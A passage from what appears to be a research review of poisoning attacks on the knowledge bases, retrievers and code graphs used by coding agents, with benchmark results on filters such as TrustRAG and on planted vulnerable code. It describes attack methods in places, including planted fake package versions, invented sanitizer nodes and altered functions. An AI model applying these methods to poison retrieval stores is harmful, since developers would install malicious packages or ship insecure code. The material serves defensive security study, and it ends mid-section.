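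The genuine records had another advantage that an operator could not count on. SetupX ranks candidates partly by their past success, and the reranker also receives the counts. According to the README, the 600 genuine records carry real counts from the experiments, while every synthetic entry started at zero. The reranker could therefore have favored the genuine records without detecting anything wrong with the others. The synthetic entries also have identifiers that begin with "noise_", which could have revealed them as noise if the reranker receives identifiers. The published excerpt of its prompt does not show whether it does.

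Two missing measurements would help decide between these explanations. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many synthetic entries reached the final three, so the agent may rarely have seen any. They also mixed all four classes in a single store. If they had tested each class separately, the context copies would show how much harm crowding does, and the grafts would show how much harm wrong advice does.

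### A stronger model and a deliberate attacker

Replacing qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92 and raised the cost about tenfold. Zhou and colleagues infer that retrieval quality and system design matter more than the model at this scale. However, they did not run Opus 4.6 without a store, so the records may have contributed nothing to its score. *REM* gives some reason to suspect this, because in its tests with five models, memory helped mid-ability agents and made the strongest ones worse. Zhou and colleagues also did not test Opus 4.6 with the noisy store, so it is unclear whether a stronger model is better at ignoring bad records or follows them more competently.

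The script combined parts at random and was not designed to target a project, match a likely query or deliver a harmful command, so none of the noise was poison. An attacker who wanted to exploit the Poetry record would keep its signals, so that the entry still matched the error, and change only the advice, perhaps by adding one package to install. Such an entry could cause harm without lowering the score, because a project with a malicious extra package can still pass the prosecutor's checks that packages import, commands launch and tests run.

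## Why vector similarity cannot tell good entries from bad

A copy of the Poetry record with one malicious package added to its advice would turn up in much the same searches as the original. Filtering by similarity score would take little extra computation, since the search has already computed the scores. Zhou and colleagues argue that their synthetic records are difficult to remove this way because they share embedding neighbourhoods with genuine ones, but they did not test such a filter. Their argument is strong for filters that use a simple threshold. Filters that look for clusters or odd wording do better against some attacks, though the most effective one also removes a lot of good material.

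### What an embedding neighbourhood is

Let f(e) be the embedding of an entry e, and let v be any vector, such as a query's. The neighbourhood of v has two exact definitions, one by rank and one by score:

N_k(v) = the k entries with the highest cos(v, f(e))

N_≥t(v) = every entry with cos(v, f(e)) ≥ t

Top-k retrieval returns N_k(q), the k entries most similar to the query vector q, however poor the matches. Threshold retrieval returns N_≥t(q), all entries whose similarity to q is at least t, so the set can be empty or contain half the store. Threshold neighbourhoods are symmetric, so if a planted entry lies in a genuine record's neighbourhood, the record also lies in the planted entry's. Top-k neighbourhoods need not be symmetric, because a genuine record can be among the planted entry's k nearest neighbours and still have k neighbours closer to it than the planted entry.

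A bad entry does harm only if it appears in N_k(q) for queries that the agent really makes. Lying close to a useful genuine entry makes this likely. If g and b are the vectors of a genuine and a bad entry, their scores for any query can differ only by a limited amount:

|cos(q, g) − cos(q, b)| ≤ √(2 − 2cos(g, b))

When all vectors are scaled to length 1, the similarity scores of a genuine entry g and a bad entry b for a query q differ by the dot product of q and g − b, which cannot exceed the length of g − b. If g and b have a similarity of 0.9998, no query can score them more than 0.02 apart. At 0.95 the limit is 0.32, so some queries could separate them clearly, but only those with a large component along g − b.

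### The argument

A similarity filter keeps or drops entries by a rule that uses only these scores. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. The filter has no information about an entry except its similarity to the query or to other entries.
2. Similarity mostly reflects topic and wording.
3. A bad entry can keep the topic and nearly all the wording of a genuine one, and change only the detail that decides whether the advice is right.
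4. Bad and genuine entries therefore get similar scores, and a threshold strict enough to remove the bad ones removes genuine ones too.

The claim about what information the filter has is true by definition. Earlier examples support the claim that a small change can make advice wrong, such as advice to import tomllib, which works in Python 3.11 but not in 3.10. The claim that similarity mostly reflects topic and wording has to be tested empirically.

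Even if embeddings registered every detail, cosine similarity could not show which of two contradictory entries is wrong. It is symmetric, so it may show that the entries differ, but identifying the wrong one requires facts about Python or Poetry that are not in the score.

### How little embeddings move

Negation has received the most study. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Nine embedding models scored the negation's similarity to the original between 0.93 and 0.97, and the paraphrase's between 0.82 and 0.95. Eight of them scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored both the same.

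Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A sentence was closer to its own negation than to a sentence on a different topic in 99.27% of cases. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, with some important information different or missing, the negation was the closer match in 51.57% of cases. For the closest paraphrases, the paraphrase was the closer match in 77.25% of cases. Embeddings therefore do reflect negation, but weakly compared with a change of topic. A genuine record written in somewhat different words could easily score below an entry that contradicts the advice the agent needs.

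Small changes to code seem to change its embedding even less. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) used the code model CodeBERT to compare vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions. The average similarity was 0.9988 and the median was 0.9998. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) also found high similarity between buggy and corrected code across about 36,000 patches.

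These values look extreme partly because security fixes are short. According to *Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning* (2023), developers could fix 52.6% of vulnerable functions by changing no more than five lines. A raw score is also hard to interpret without the same model's score for unrelated functions, because some models rate almost everything as similar. In Cao's tests, one family of models scored sentences on different topics between 0.6 and 1. The 0.9988 average therefore shows that the two versions are very close, but not how much closer they are than two unrelated functions.

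There is less evidence on version numbers. In one patch that Farhad and Dass describe, the developers replaced a check for "this version or later" with a check for one exact version, and the similarity was still 0.96. Replacing "Python 3.11" with "Python 3.9" in a paragraph of advice changes less text than that patch did, so it would probably change the embedding less, but this is an extrapolation.

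### Could a better embedding solve this?

The vector may contain information that the similarity score doesn't reflect. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, adding "not" shifted the text vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If the vectors with and without "not" have equal length, a shift of that size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.95, close to Cao's figures. So the vector encoded the negation, but the negation barely lowered the similarity score.

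Researchers have proposed ways to make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to it, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on artificial examples. These methods make contradictions easier to notice, but they can also make retrieval worse. An agent about to install packages with pip needs to find the record that warns against doing so. If an embedding placed "use pip" far from "do not use pip", the search might miss the warning. Because of this conflict, Cao applies the new weights only to tasks that depend on negation.

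Similarity is more promising when it is combined with labeled examples. *VulCoCo* (2025) looks for copies of known vulnerable functions. It finds the vulnerable function most similar to the code being checked, then compares the code with the fixed version of that function. If the code is closer to the fixed version, VulCoCo discards the match. Similarity is informative here because someone has already established which version is unsafe. The method would not help with an unrecorded flaw, or with a Poetry record whose advice has no known bad counterpart.

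### Four scores and no threshold

Suppose a search for the Poetry error "version solving failed" returns four records. The scores are invented.

| Advice in the record | Similarity to the query | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lock file and resolve the conflict inside Poetry | 0.88 | Yes |
| Skip Poetry and install the packages with pip | 0.86 | No |
| Check which Python versions the dependencies allow | 0.81 | Yes |
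| Delete version limits from the project file until the error stops | 0.78 | No |

With a minimum score of 0.80, the filter drops the last record but keeps the advice to use pip. A minimum of 0.87 removes both bad records, but also the sound advice about Python versions. Setting a maximum instead, on the theory that poisoned entries match suspiciously well, also fails, because any maximum low enough to exclude the pip advice (0.86) also excludes the best record (0.88).

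We could write a rule that accepts 0.88 and 0.81 and rejects the other two scores only because we already know which entries are good, and the next query would produce different scores. A minimum score is still useful for keeping out records that are irrelevant to the query.

### When the harmful part is not embedded

Some knowledge bases embed only part of each entry. They might embed the description of a problem for search and store the fix as attached text, which the agent sees only after retrieval. If an attacker copies a description exactly and attaches a different fix, the two entries have identical vectors and identical scores for every query. A filter that uses only the vectors must treat both entries the same or choose between them arbitrarily.

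Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a question-answering agent with a memory of 10,000 entries. Each entry had a key for searching and a value for the agent to read. For the planted entries, they used the target question's own embedding as the key and put the harmful text in the value. This gave the planted entries a similarity of 1, the maximum, so no genuine entry could score higher. They found the agent highly vulnerable.

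### Crowding

Bad entries can also push good ones out of the results. In the noisy version of SetupX's store, 1,770 of the 2,370 entries were synthetic. If every entry were equally likely to reach the top k, the chance that none of those k was genuine would be

P = C(1770, k) / C(2370, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the top three, this is (1770/2370) × (1769/2369) × (1768/2368), or about 42%. For the top ten, it is about 5%. On this assumption, an agent that received the top three results directly would often see no genuine record, while a reranker that chose from ten would nearly always have at least one to pick. That record might still be about a different problem.

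Real searches do not draw entries at random, and assuming that they do is probably too pessimistic for SetupX. A query about Poetry mainly retrieves entries that mention Poetry's errors. For every four genuine records, there were four copies with the same advice and, on average, three entries that attached the same errors to advice from elsewhere. If a search returned only these entries, roughly 73% of them (8 out of 11) would have the original advice. This estimate leaves out the vague entries, but it shows how a store that is three-quarters noise could still return mostly sound advice.

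A deliberate attacker can make bad entries far more common among retrieved results than in the store as a whole. Zhang and colleagues attacked a system that answered questions from about 2.7 million texts, mostly unrelated to any given question. In one attack, they planted about five texts per target question, each containing the question word for word. More than nine in ten of the texts retrieved for those questions were poisoned. An operator who measured the share of bad texts in the whole store would have found it close to zero.

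Good entries can crowd out bad ones in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues added five texts supporting the correct answer to each question, the success rate of this attack fell from 62% to 11%. With 30 texts, it fell to 3%. The conditions favored the defense because every added text began with the question, which raised its similarity score. Still, bad entries should have the most influence on topics with few genuine ones.

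### Merging near-duplicates

One response to crowding is to merge nearly identical entries. SetupX checks for records with a similarity of at least 0.85 and, when the language model confirms a match, normally combines the two records' error signals and advice.

In this design, the similarity score only selects candidates, and the language model reads them and makes the decision. Merging everything above 0.85 without the language model could be harmful. That rule would have merged the sentence in Cao's example with its negation under any of the nine models, and a typical vulnerable function with its patched version under CodeBERT. The exact cutoffs would differ for SetupX's embedding model, which neither study tested, but no cutoff can distinguish a redundant copy from a correction.

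Merging can also contaminate good records, because if the model accepts a poisoned entry as a duplicate, the bad advice becomes part of a genuine record. An attacker who wants to avoid merging can reword entries until their similarity falls below the cutoff, as long as they still rank well for the target query. Deduplication therefore helps control the number of copies but offers little protection against a single well-written bad entry.

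### Filters that look for signs of an attack

Attackers can leave traces that a single similarity score does not reveal but other measurements can detect. An attacker who optimizes text to match a query may produce strange wording, and several planted entries aimed at the same question may resemble one another more than genuine entries do.

Zhang and colleagues tested three filters of this type, among seven defenses in all:

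- A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and removes texts above a cutoff. Perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n tokens (words or parts of words). Random strings score high and fluent prose scores low.
- A norm filter removes texts whose embedding vectors are unusually long.
- TrustRAG divides the retrieved texts into clusters and discards those it suspects. It then asks the language model to answer from its own knowledge and whatever texts remain.

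The benchmark used general questions instead of code, and GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote the answers. Each attack had 100 target questions, and the system retrieved five texts per question. The attack success rate below is for the Natural Questions dataset and is the share of questions for which the system gave the attacker's intended answer.

| What the attacker planted | No defense | Perplexity | Norm | TrustRAG |
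|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question and a false passage | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| The question and an order to give the false answer | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| Text optimized against the embedding model | 51% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| The question and a false passage designed to work alone | 88% | 89% | 89% | 4% |
| A trigger phrase and an order to refuse to answer | 99% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The perplexity and norm filters had almost no effect. The norm filter was poorly suited to this system because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so an attacker gains nothing by making it longer. Perplexity filtering did have some effect on other datasets. On one drawn from Bing searches, it reduced the trigger-phrase attack's success rate from 100% to 40%, presumably because an optimized trigger looks like gibberish. The fluent false passage succeeded in 81% of cases on that dataset with or without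 the filter.

Perplexity might be even less useful for coding agents. Language models assign low probability to many of the file paths, error codes and version numbers in genuine entries, so malicious advice in plain English could easily have lower perplexity than the genuine entries around it.

### Why the cluster filter worked, and what it cost

TrustRAG's results are an exception to the pessimistic argument. On Natural Questions, its clustering step missed at most 2% of the retrieved poison in each of the seven attacks that aimed for a particular false answer. The planted texts for a question had a common purpose and often the same opening words, so their vectors were close together, while genuine texts about the same question were more varied.

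But the filter detects resemblance between texts, and genuine texts can also resemble one another. When one of the 13 attacks failed to get its poison retrieved, TrustRAG still discarded 26% of the harmless texts on Natural Questions and 50% on the Bing dataset. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers fell from 99% without the defense to 82% with it.

TrustRAG discarded a much larger share of harmless texts when the store had many good texts on each question. On Natural Questions with five extra correct texts per question, it discarded between 78% and 100% of harmless texts, depending on the attack. With 30, it discarded at least 91%. On the Bing dataset, it discarded at least 46% with five extra texts and at least 62% with 30. According to Zhang and colleagues, the clustering step often removed every retrieved text, even when all of them were harmless.

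On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD with 30 extra texts, the TrustRAG defense did far more harm than the attack. Under the attack that planted the question and a false passage, the undefended system answered 89% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 4%. With TrustRAG, it answered 53% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 6%.

The extra texts were an unusually hard test, since one language model wrote them all and each began with the same question. But a coding agent's knowledge base could also contain very similar texts. If 20 projects hit the same Poetry error, the agent may write 20 similar records that each quote the same message, and a cluster filter could mistake them for a coordinated attack. TrustRAG can partly compensate for discarded texts by using the language model's own knowledge, but that knowledge may not cover the recent or internal software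 for which an agent needs a knowledge base.

### Poison designed to blend in

Later attackers can also design poison with these filters in mind. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested this with a different attack that corrupts the embedding model as well as the store. The attacker secretly trains an embedding model to favor code containing a particular word, and a developer downloads it. The attacker then plants vulnerable snippets that use the word as a variable name, choosing words and positions that look natural in vulnerable code.

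The researchers applied three filters and measured recall, the share of planted snippets each caught. They ran the test for "given", "file" and "get", three words that might occur in a user's request. For comparison, they also tested two older attacks, with enough planted snippets to be about as successful.

| Filter | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the embeddings | 61–95% | 55–75% |
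| Outliers in the embeddings | 2–15% | 0% |
| Unusual tokens in the code | 69–100% | 55–70% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the new attack consistently evades detection, but that claim is too strong given the cluster filter's results. For the word "get", that filter caught 75% of the new attack's snippets, compared with 61% and 72% for the older attacks. The new attack's percentages also appear to be based on only about 20 snippets per word, ten in each of two settings, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. The outlier filter failed more clearly against the new attack, but it had barely worked against the older ones either.

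The token filter did worse than its recall suggests. It never flagged the attacker's trigger words. It removed snippets because of ordinary words that it wrongly flagged, and it flagged the same words in a knowledge base with no poisoned entries. Much of its apparent success was therefore accidental, and it would also have removed genuine code.

Li and colleagues write that directly poisoning a knowledge base "often lacks stealthiness", because an attacker usually has to plant many entries to be sure that the search finds one. This seems to favor filtering, but they offer it as a reason to study corrupted embedding models, and their experiment does not compare those with direct poisoning. The claim is plausible for an attacker who wants to affect every request that contains a common word such as "file". An attacker who can predict a specific query needs far fewer entries, as the benchmark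 on general questions showed. An entry that copies a query word for word might look suspicious in an encyclopedia, but a genuine experience record is supposed to quote the error message it explains.

None of these filters addresses honest mistakes, which leave no trace of an attack to find.

### Searching text or a code graph instead

An agent can avoid embeddings, as Claude Code does when it searches a project's files with grep. This defeats poison that relies on a quirk of the embedding model, but not poison that contains the words the agent is likely to search for. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that copied the question exactly needed no access to the embedding model. Similarly, a text search for an exact error message would find a poisoned entry that quotes it.

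Another alternative is a code graph, which represents a codebase as a network. The nodes are functions, classes and packages, and the links show which function calls which or which project depends on which package. The agent runs a structured query, such as one for the functions between a web request and the database, and gets exact matches instead of the most similar text.

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) showed that false entries in a code graph can also mislead agents. They altered a working graph of about 42 million nodes. In one test, an agent had to judge whether user input could reach a database without a safety check, which would let an attacker inject database commands. With the original graph, the agent correctly replied that it could not confirm any check. The researchers then added three function nodes, including one for ValidateAndSanitizeInput,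 an input-cleaning function that did not exist in the code. The agent followed the invented links and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

In another test, the researchers gave a real package a fake version 99.0.1 with a download address that an attacker would control. The agent reported it as the latest version. The researchers could also mislead agents without adding nodes, by editing an existing node to mark a vulnerability as fixed.

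Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 attempts each. When the prompts directed the models to the relevant question, the models accepted the false information in all 269 valid attempts. With open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, so the 100% rate does not show how often agents would be fooled in general. GPT-5.1 rejected the false data when it appeared directly in the prompt but always accepted it when a graph query returned it.

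The attack requires permission to change the graph. In the system tested, agents and their users connected through a shared account with read and write access, so any authenticated user could have made these changes. Making that account read-only removed the direct route. An attacker could still try to corrupt the process that builds the graph, or contribute real code with a misleading name, such as a function called ValidateAndSanitizeInput that does nothing.

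Telling the models to be more cautious had no effect. Letting them check the graph against other tools reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, but the choice of second source matters. In a follow-up to the test with the invented function, the agent searched the project's work items and found no mention of the supposed fix. It kept its conclusion, reasoning that teams do not track every code change in work items.

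## Vulnerable code planted among genuine examples

A false entry in a code graph misinforms an agent about a program. A planted code example can do more lasting damage, because the model may copy its flaw into the program it is writing. For this to happen, the search has to return the planted example for an ordinary request, and the model then has to reproduce the flaw.

Gadey and colleagues, who call their attack CodePoisonRAG, put both conditions into one formula:

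Succᵢ = 𝕀[pᵢ ∈ E′(qᵢ) ∧ CWE(y′ᵢ, wᵢ) = 1]

Here i numbers the programming tasks the attacker expects users to request. For task i, pᵢ is the planted example, qᵢ is the user's request and wᵢ is the type of flaw the attacker wants. E′(qᵢ) is the set of examples that reach the model after search and reranking, and y′ᵢ is the code the model writes. The primes indicate that the store contains planted entries. CWE(y′ᵢ, wᵢ) equals 1 if the code contains flaw wᵢ and 0 otherwise. The name comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software flaws. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∧ means "and", and 𝕀 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

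The attack success rate is the average of Succᵢ over all tasks. It equals the share of requests that retrieve the planted example, multiplied by the share of those requests in which the flaw appears. If the search returns the example for 40% of requests and the model copies the flaw in half of those cases, the rate is 20%.

The formula also counts flaws that the model would have written anyway, so a success rate means little without a control run. The formula does not measure whether the code works.

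### An attacker who knows the request

Gadey and colleagues describe *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) as the first direct study of this threat. Lin, Chen and colleagues used 12,053 C, C++, Java and Python functions from real projects, each in two versions, before and after a security fix. The fixed versions formed the knowledge base. Each request described one of the functions, and the model wrote its code after seeing one example, the top-ranked search result. A language model then judged whether the code was vulnerable.

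In one scenario, the attacker knows what users will request, perhaps from public project plans or code review discussions. For each request, the researchers planted the vulnerable functions that matched it best. The best match would usually be the unfixed version of the requested function. The fixed version stayed in the store and competed with it for retrieval.

When one vulnerable function was planted, embedding search returned it for 38% of requests. Lin and colleagues measured the search separately and found that it ranked the right function first for 79% of requests. If the search could not tell the vulnerable version from the genuine one, it would return the vulnerable one in about half of those cases, or about 40% of all requests, which is close to the observed rate.

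The table shows the percentage of generated functions that the judge considered vulnerable, and compares this attacker with one who sees only the store.

| | No planted code | Knows the request, 1 entry | Knows the request, 9 entries | Sees only the store, about 2,400 entries | Sees only the store, about 12,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18 | 34 | 37 | 28 | 38 |
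| CodeLlama 13B | 29 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25 | 44 | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| *Requests that retrieved planted code* | 0 | 38 | 42 | 9 | 42 |

Planting one vulnerable function per request raised the share of generated code that was vulnerable by 16 to 19 percentage points. Lin and colleagues write that a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. This is easy to misread, because CodeLlama's code was already vulnerable 29% of the time without poison. Each request also had its own planted function, so no single entry affected half of the output.

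### An attacker who sees only the store

In the other scenario, the attacker can read the knowledge base but does not know what users will request. The researchers grouped similar functions, picked the most typical functions in each group and planted the closest vulnerable match for each. Planting 9,642 functions this way caused vulnerable code to be retrieved for 35% of requests, slightly less than the other attacker achieved with one function per request.

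Lin and colleagues conclude that hiding users' intentions makes poisoning much harder. That is true for an attacker targeting a few particular requests, who can plant a handful of entries instead of thousands if the requests are known. But the entry counts exaggerate the difference. The blind attacker's thousands of entries covered all 12,053 test requests, and an attacker who knew those requests would also have needed one entry for each. Per planted entry, the blind attack did at least as well. However, every test request described a function already in the store, so an attacker who could read the store could infer the requests. The blind attack might lack that advantage in practice.

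Keyword search returned vulnerable code much less often, mostly because it failed to find anything relevant. With one planted function per request, it returned vulnerable code for only 5% of requests, but it ranked the right function first for just 14%.

The keyword results also show a problem with the measurements. With nine planted functions, keyword search returned vulnerable code for 7% of requests, yet the vulnerable share of Llama-3's output rose by 11 points. Planted code can't affect the output for requests where it wasn't retrieved, so something else in the generation or judging must have shifted the results by several points. In samples checked by hand, the judge's accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. The increase of 16 to 19 points under embedding search is probably too large to be an artifact, but its exact size is uncertain.

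The researchers measured code quality by textual similarity to the fixed function, and it barely changed. With embedding search and one planted function, GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.75, CodeLlama's fell from 0.77 to 0.75 and DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The researchers did not run the code, and these scores are weak evidence that it still worked. A vulnerable function is usually almost identical to its fixed version, so a model could copy either one and get a similar score.

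### One altered function for each task

Lin and colleagues planted existing vulnerable functions. In September 2026, Gadey and colleagues tested an attacker who creates new ones for chosen tasks. The attacker picks a task and a type of flaw that fits it, starts from a sound function, and changes how it handles untrusted input so that a safety check is missing or ineffective. The function still works, and the attacker adds a comment claiming that the code is safe.

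The researchers wrote 85 vulnerable functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, and added them to 12,053 genuine ones, making up 0.7% of the store. An embedding search and a reranker selected three examples for each request. Every planted function was among the three selected for its own request. The attack succeeded in 68 of 85 cases (80%) with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, and in 79 (93%) with Code Llama 13B.

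As a control, the researchers gave Code Llama harmless counterparts instead of the planted functions. It still wrote the target flaw in 25 of the 85 cases.

| Flaw | Cases | Qwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Code Llama | Code Llama, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input not validated (C) | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Memory access outside a buffer (C) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Copying too much data into a buffer (C) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
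| User can reach files outside a folder (Java) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| User can run system commands (Java) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| User can put scripts into a web page (Java) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| User can alter a database query (Java) | 10 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| User can run program code (Java) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (Java) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| User can make the server contact any address (Java) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

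For Code Llama, the planted functions raised the rate of vulnerable code by 54 cases in 85, or about 64 percentage points. The increase varied widely by type of flaw. Even with harmless examples, Code Llama often wrote code that let users put scripts into web pages, so the planted functions made less difference there. It rarely wrote code that let users run program code unless an example did so. The other two models had no control run, so some of their 68 successes may be flaws they would have written anyway.

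The false comments made little difference, as the attack on Code Llama succeeded in 77 cases without them and 79 with them. The models seem to have followed the code itself, so stripping comments from entries would not have helped much. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) describes the reverse attack, in which the example code is correct and the attacker puts a meaningless-looking string in the surrounding text to steer the model toward a flaw. That attack assumes the assistant runs on an openly available model or a version of one.

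The exact rates depend on which language model judges the outputs. GLM-5.1, the main judge, found the target flaw in 68 of Qwen's 85 outputs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, applying the same rules, found it in all 85. Gadey and colleagues reasonably prefer GLM-5.1 as the stronger and more conservative judge, but the 20-percentage-point difference between the judges is larger than the gap between the three generators.

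### Did the planted functions face real competition?

A perfect retrieval score is more impressive if each planted function competed with the genuine function it came from. Gadey and colleagues imply that it did, since the attack adds planted functions without removing anything, and both the store and the starting functions come from the same collection of fixed code. But they do not report where the originals ranked, and their description of the control raises doubt about whether the originals were in the store. The control involves adding the harmless counterparts, which would be unnecessary if they were already there.

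Another result suggests that many of the planted functions were not close copies of the originals. Qwen's outputs scored 0.594 for similarity to the planted functions but only 0.169 for similarity to the originals. If each pair had differed by only a missing check, the scores should have been much closer. The originals may therefore have been poor matches for the requests, even if they were in the store.

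The competition was clearer in Lin and colleagues' study, where the genuine function was in the store and usually ranked above the planted one. However, their model was given only one example, whereas in CodePoisonRAG a planted function only had to rank in the top three. If a model receives both a sound function and a flawed one, the result depends on which it follows, and neither study measured that directly.

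The test requests also favored CodePoisonRAG's attacker, because the researchers stored each planted function with a request describing its purpose and then tested with those same requests. To check how much the wording mattered, they paraphrased every request. The average similarity between request and planted function fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but the search still returned all 85 planted functions, and the attack on Code Llama succeeded in 78 cases. So the attacker does not need to guess the exact wording, although the paraphrases still asked for the same functionality.

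The attack was much weaker on requests that were not written with the planted functions in mind. The researchers tested 50 such requests from another security benchmark, covering the same types of flaw. A planted function reached the model for eight of them, and the flaw appeared in six of those eight cases, for an overall rate of 12%. The rate was low mainly because the planted functions were rarely retrieved. An attacker who guesses the task correctly can expect results closer to the main experiment, but neither study measured how often real users make requests an attacker could have predicted.

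Gadey and colleagues compare their attack with Lin and colleagues' earlier one, but for these reasons the results are not directly comparable. On four types of flaw that both studies tested with Code Llama, they report an average success rate of 0.97 for their own attack and 0.67 for the earlier one. The two studies used different requests and different judges, and the 0.67 covers only requests for which the search had returned vulnerable code.

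### Across programming languages

Lin and colleagues write that models were most likely to produce vulnerable code in C++ and less likely to in Java. The difference almost disappeared in their strongest test, which used embedding search and five planted functions per request. Averaged over the four models, the share of vulnerable code was 45% for C and Python, 46% for Java and 47% for C++. With keyword search, the shares varied more, from 30% for C to 42% for C++. Lin and colleagues do not give each language's rate without poisoning, so we cannot tell from these figures which language had the largest increase in vulnerable code.

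In CodePoisonRAG, the planted functions changed Code Llama's output more in C than in Java. In C, the target flaw appeared in all 20 cases with the planted functions and in one without them. In Java, it appeared in 59 of 65 cases with them and 24 without. The difference may not be due to the language, because the flaws also differed, and the researchers wrote the Java functions by hand but generated the C ones with a language model.

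A store may also hold examples in a different programming language from the one the user wants. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Across Programming Language Silos*, tested this with tasks in 13 languages and example code in Python or Java. They corrupted the examples by reversing logical conditions, altering branches, introducing syntax errors or changing names and constants. They measured whether the resulting programs passed their tests, so the study bears only indirectly on security.

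Three models trained on many languages solved 59% of the Python tasks without examples, 95% with clean Python examples, which included correct solutions, and 39% with corrupted ones. For Java tasks with Java examples, the figures were 60%, 99% and 47%. Corrupted examples in either Python or Java did much less harm in the other 12 languages, where the models' scores averaged about four points below their scores with no examples.

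Reversed logic did more damage than syntax errors, which suggests that the models copied what an example did more than how it was written. A missing security check affects what the code does, so the flaw might remain after the code is translated into another programming language. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and none of their models had more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Why the code passes its tests

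Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a security hole in a finished product has to keep the code working, because a developer would throw away broken code. Functional tests check only what the user requested, so they miss the hole. For example, a function that serves log files can return every legitimate file correctly but also return a password file from another folder.

Coding agents write vulnerable code even without poisoned entries. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 programming tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities, with separate hidden tests for function and security. The task descriptions never mention security. Six agents, including ones running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks but passed both sets on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Most of the code that a user would have accepted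 on the functional tests alone was therefore vulnerable. The researchers chose tasks where a vulnerability was known to be possible, so agents should do better on ordinary code.

In one case, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings. It wrote 33 of its own checks and fixed a bug they exposed. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because its file parser let an uploaded file create program objects of the uploader's choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed both sets of tests.

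Some vulnerable code returns the right output and differs from secure code only in its timing, so a test that checks only the output would miss the flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django. The secure version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every response takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, and an attacker could use the time difference to work out which usernames exist.

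An agent that runs its tests before finishing has no reason to reject code like this, and telemetry would count the code's success in favor of the planted example. However, neither poisoning study ran functional tests on the code its models produced. Gadey and colleagues had the judge check that each output still matched the task. Most of the poisoned code probably worked, since the planted functions did, but the studies do not establish how much of it did.

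### Which models have been tested

Apart from Qwen 3.5 9B, the models in the two main studies date from 2024 or earlier. In a follow-up, *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), Lin's group planted five examples per request, and only about half of the code from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 was secure. Qwen 3.5 9B came out in February 2026 but is small, and Gadey and colleagues turned off their models' built-in reasoning, which may have made the models less likely to detect the flaw. Even so, CodeGuarder, a defense that adds security advice to the prompt, cut the attack's success rate against Qwen from 0.80 to 0.40.

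None of these poisoning studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, which involved no attack. Each of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code at least 25 percentage points less often when similar code nearby was insecure. Newer models can therefore still copy a flaw, as poisoning requires, at least when the example belongs to the project they are working on.

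The poisoning studies also tested a simpler system than a coding agent. Their models received a request and some examples, then wrote one function in a single step. An agent can read the rest of the project, where it might find an existing safety check to reuse, and it can revise its code after running it. But an agent also searches repeatedly, which gives a planted example more chances to be retrieved.

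## False documentation and planted experience records

A planted function harms a project only if the model copies its flaw into new code. False documentation can do harm more directly, because documentation names the packages to install. A package is published code that other programs can reuse, and installing one can run its author's code on the developer's machine. An attacker can therefore plant a page that is accurate except for one package name.

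### Recommending the attacker's package

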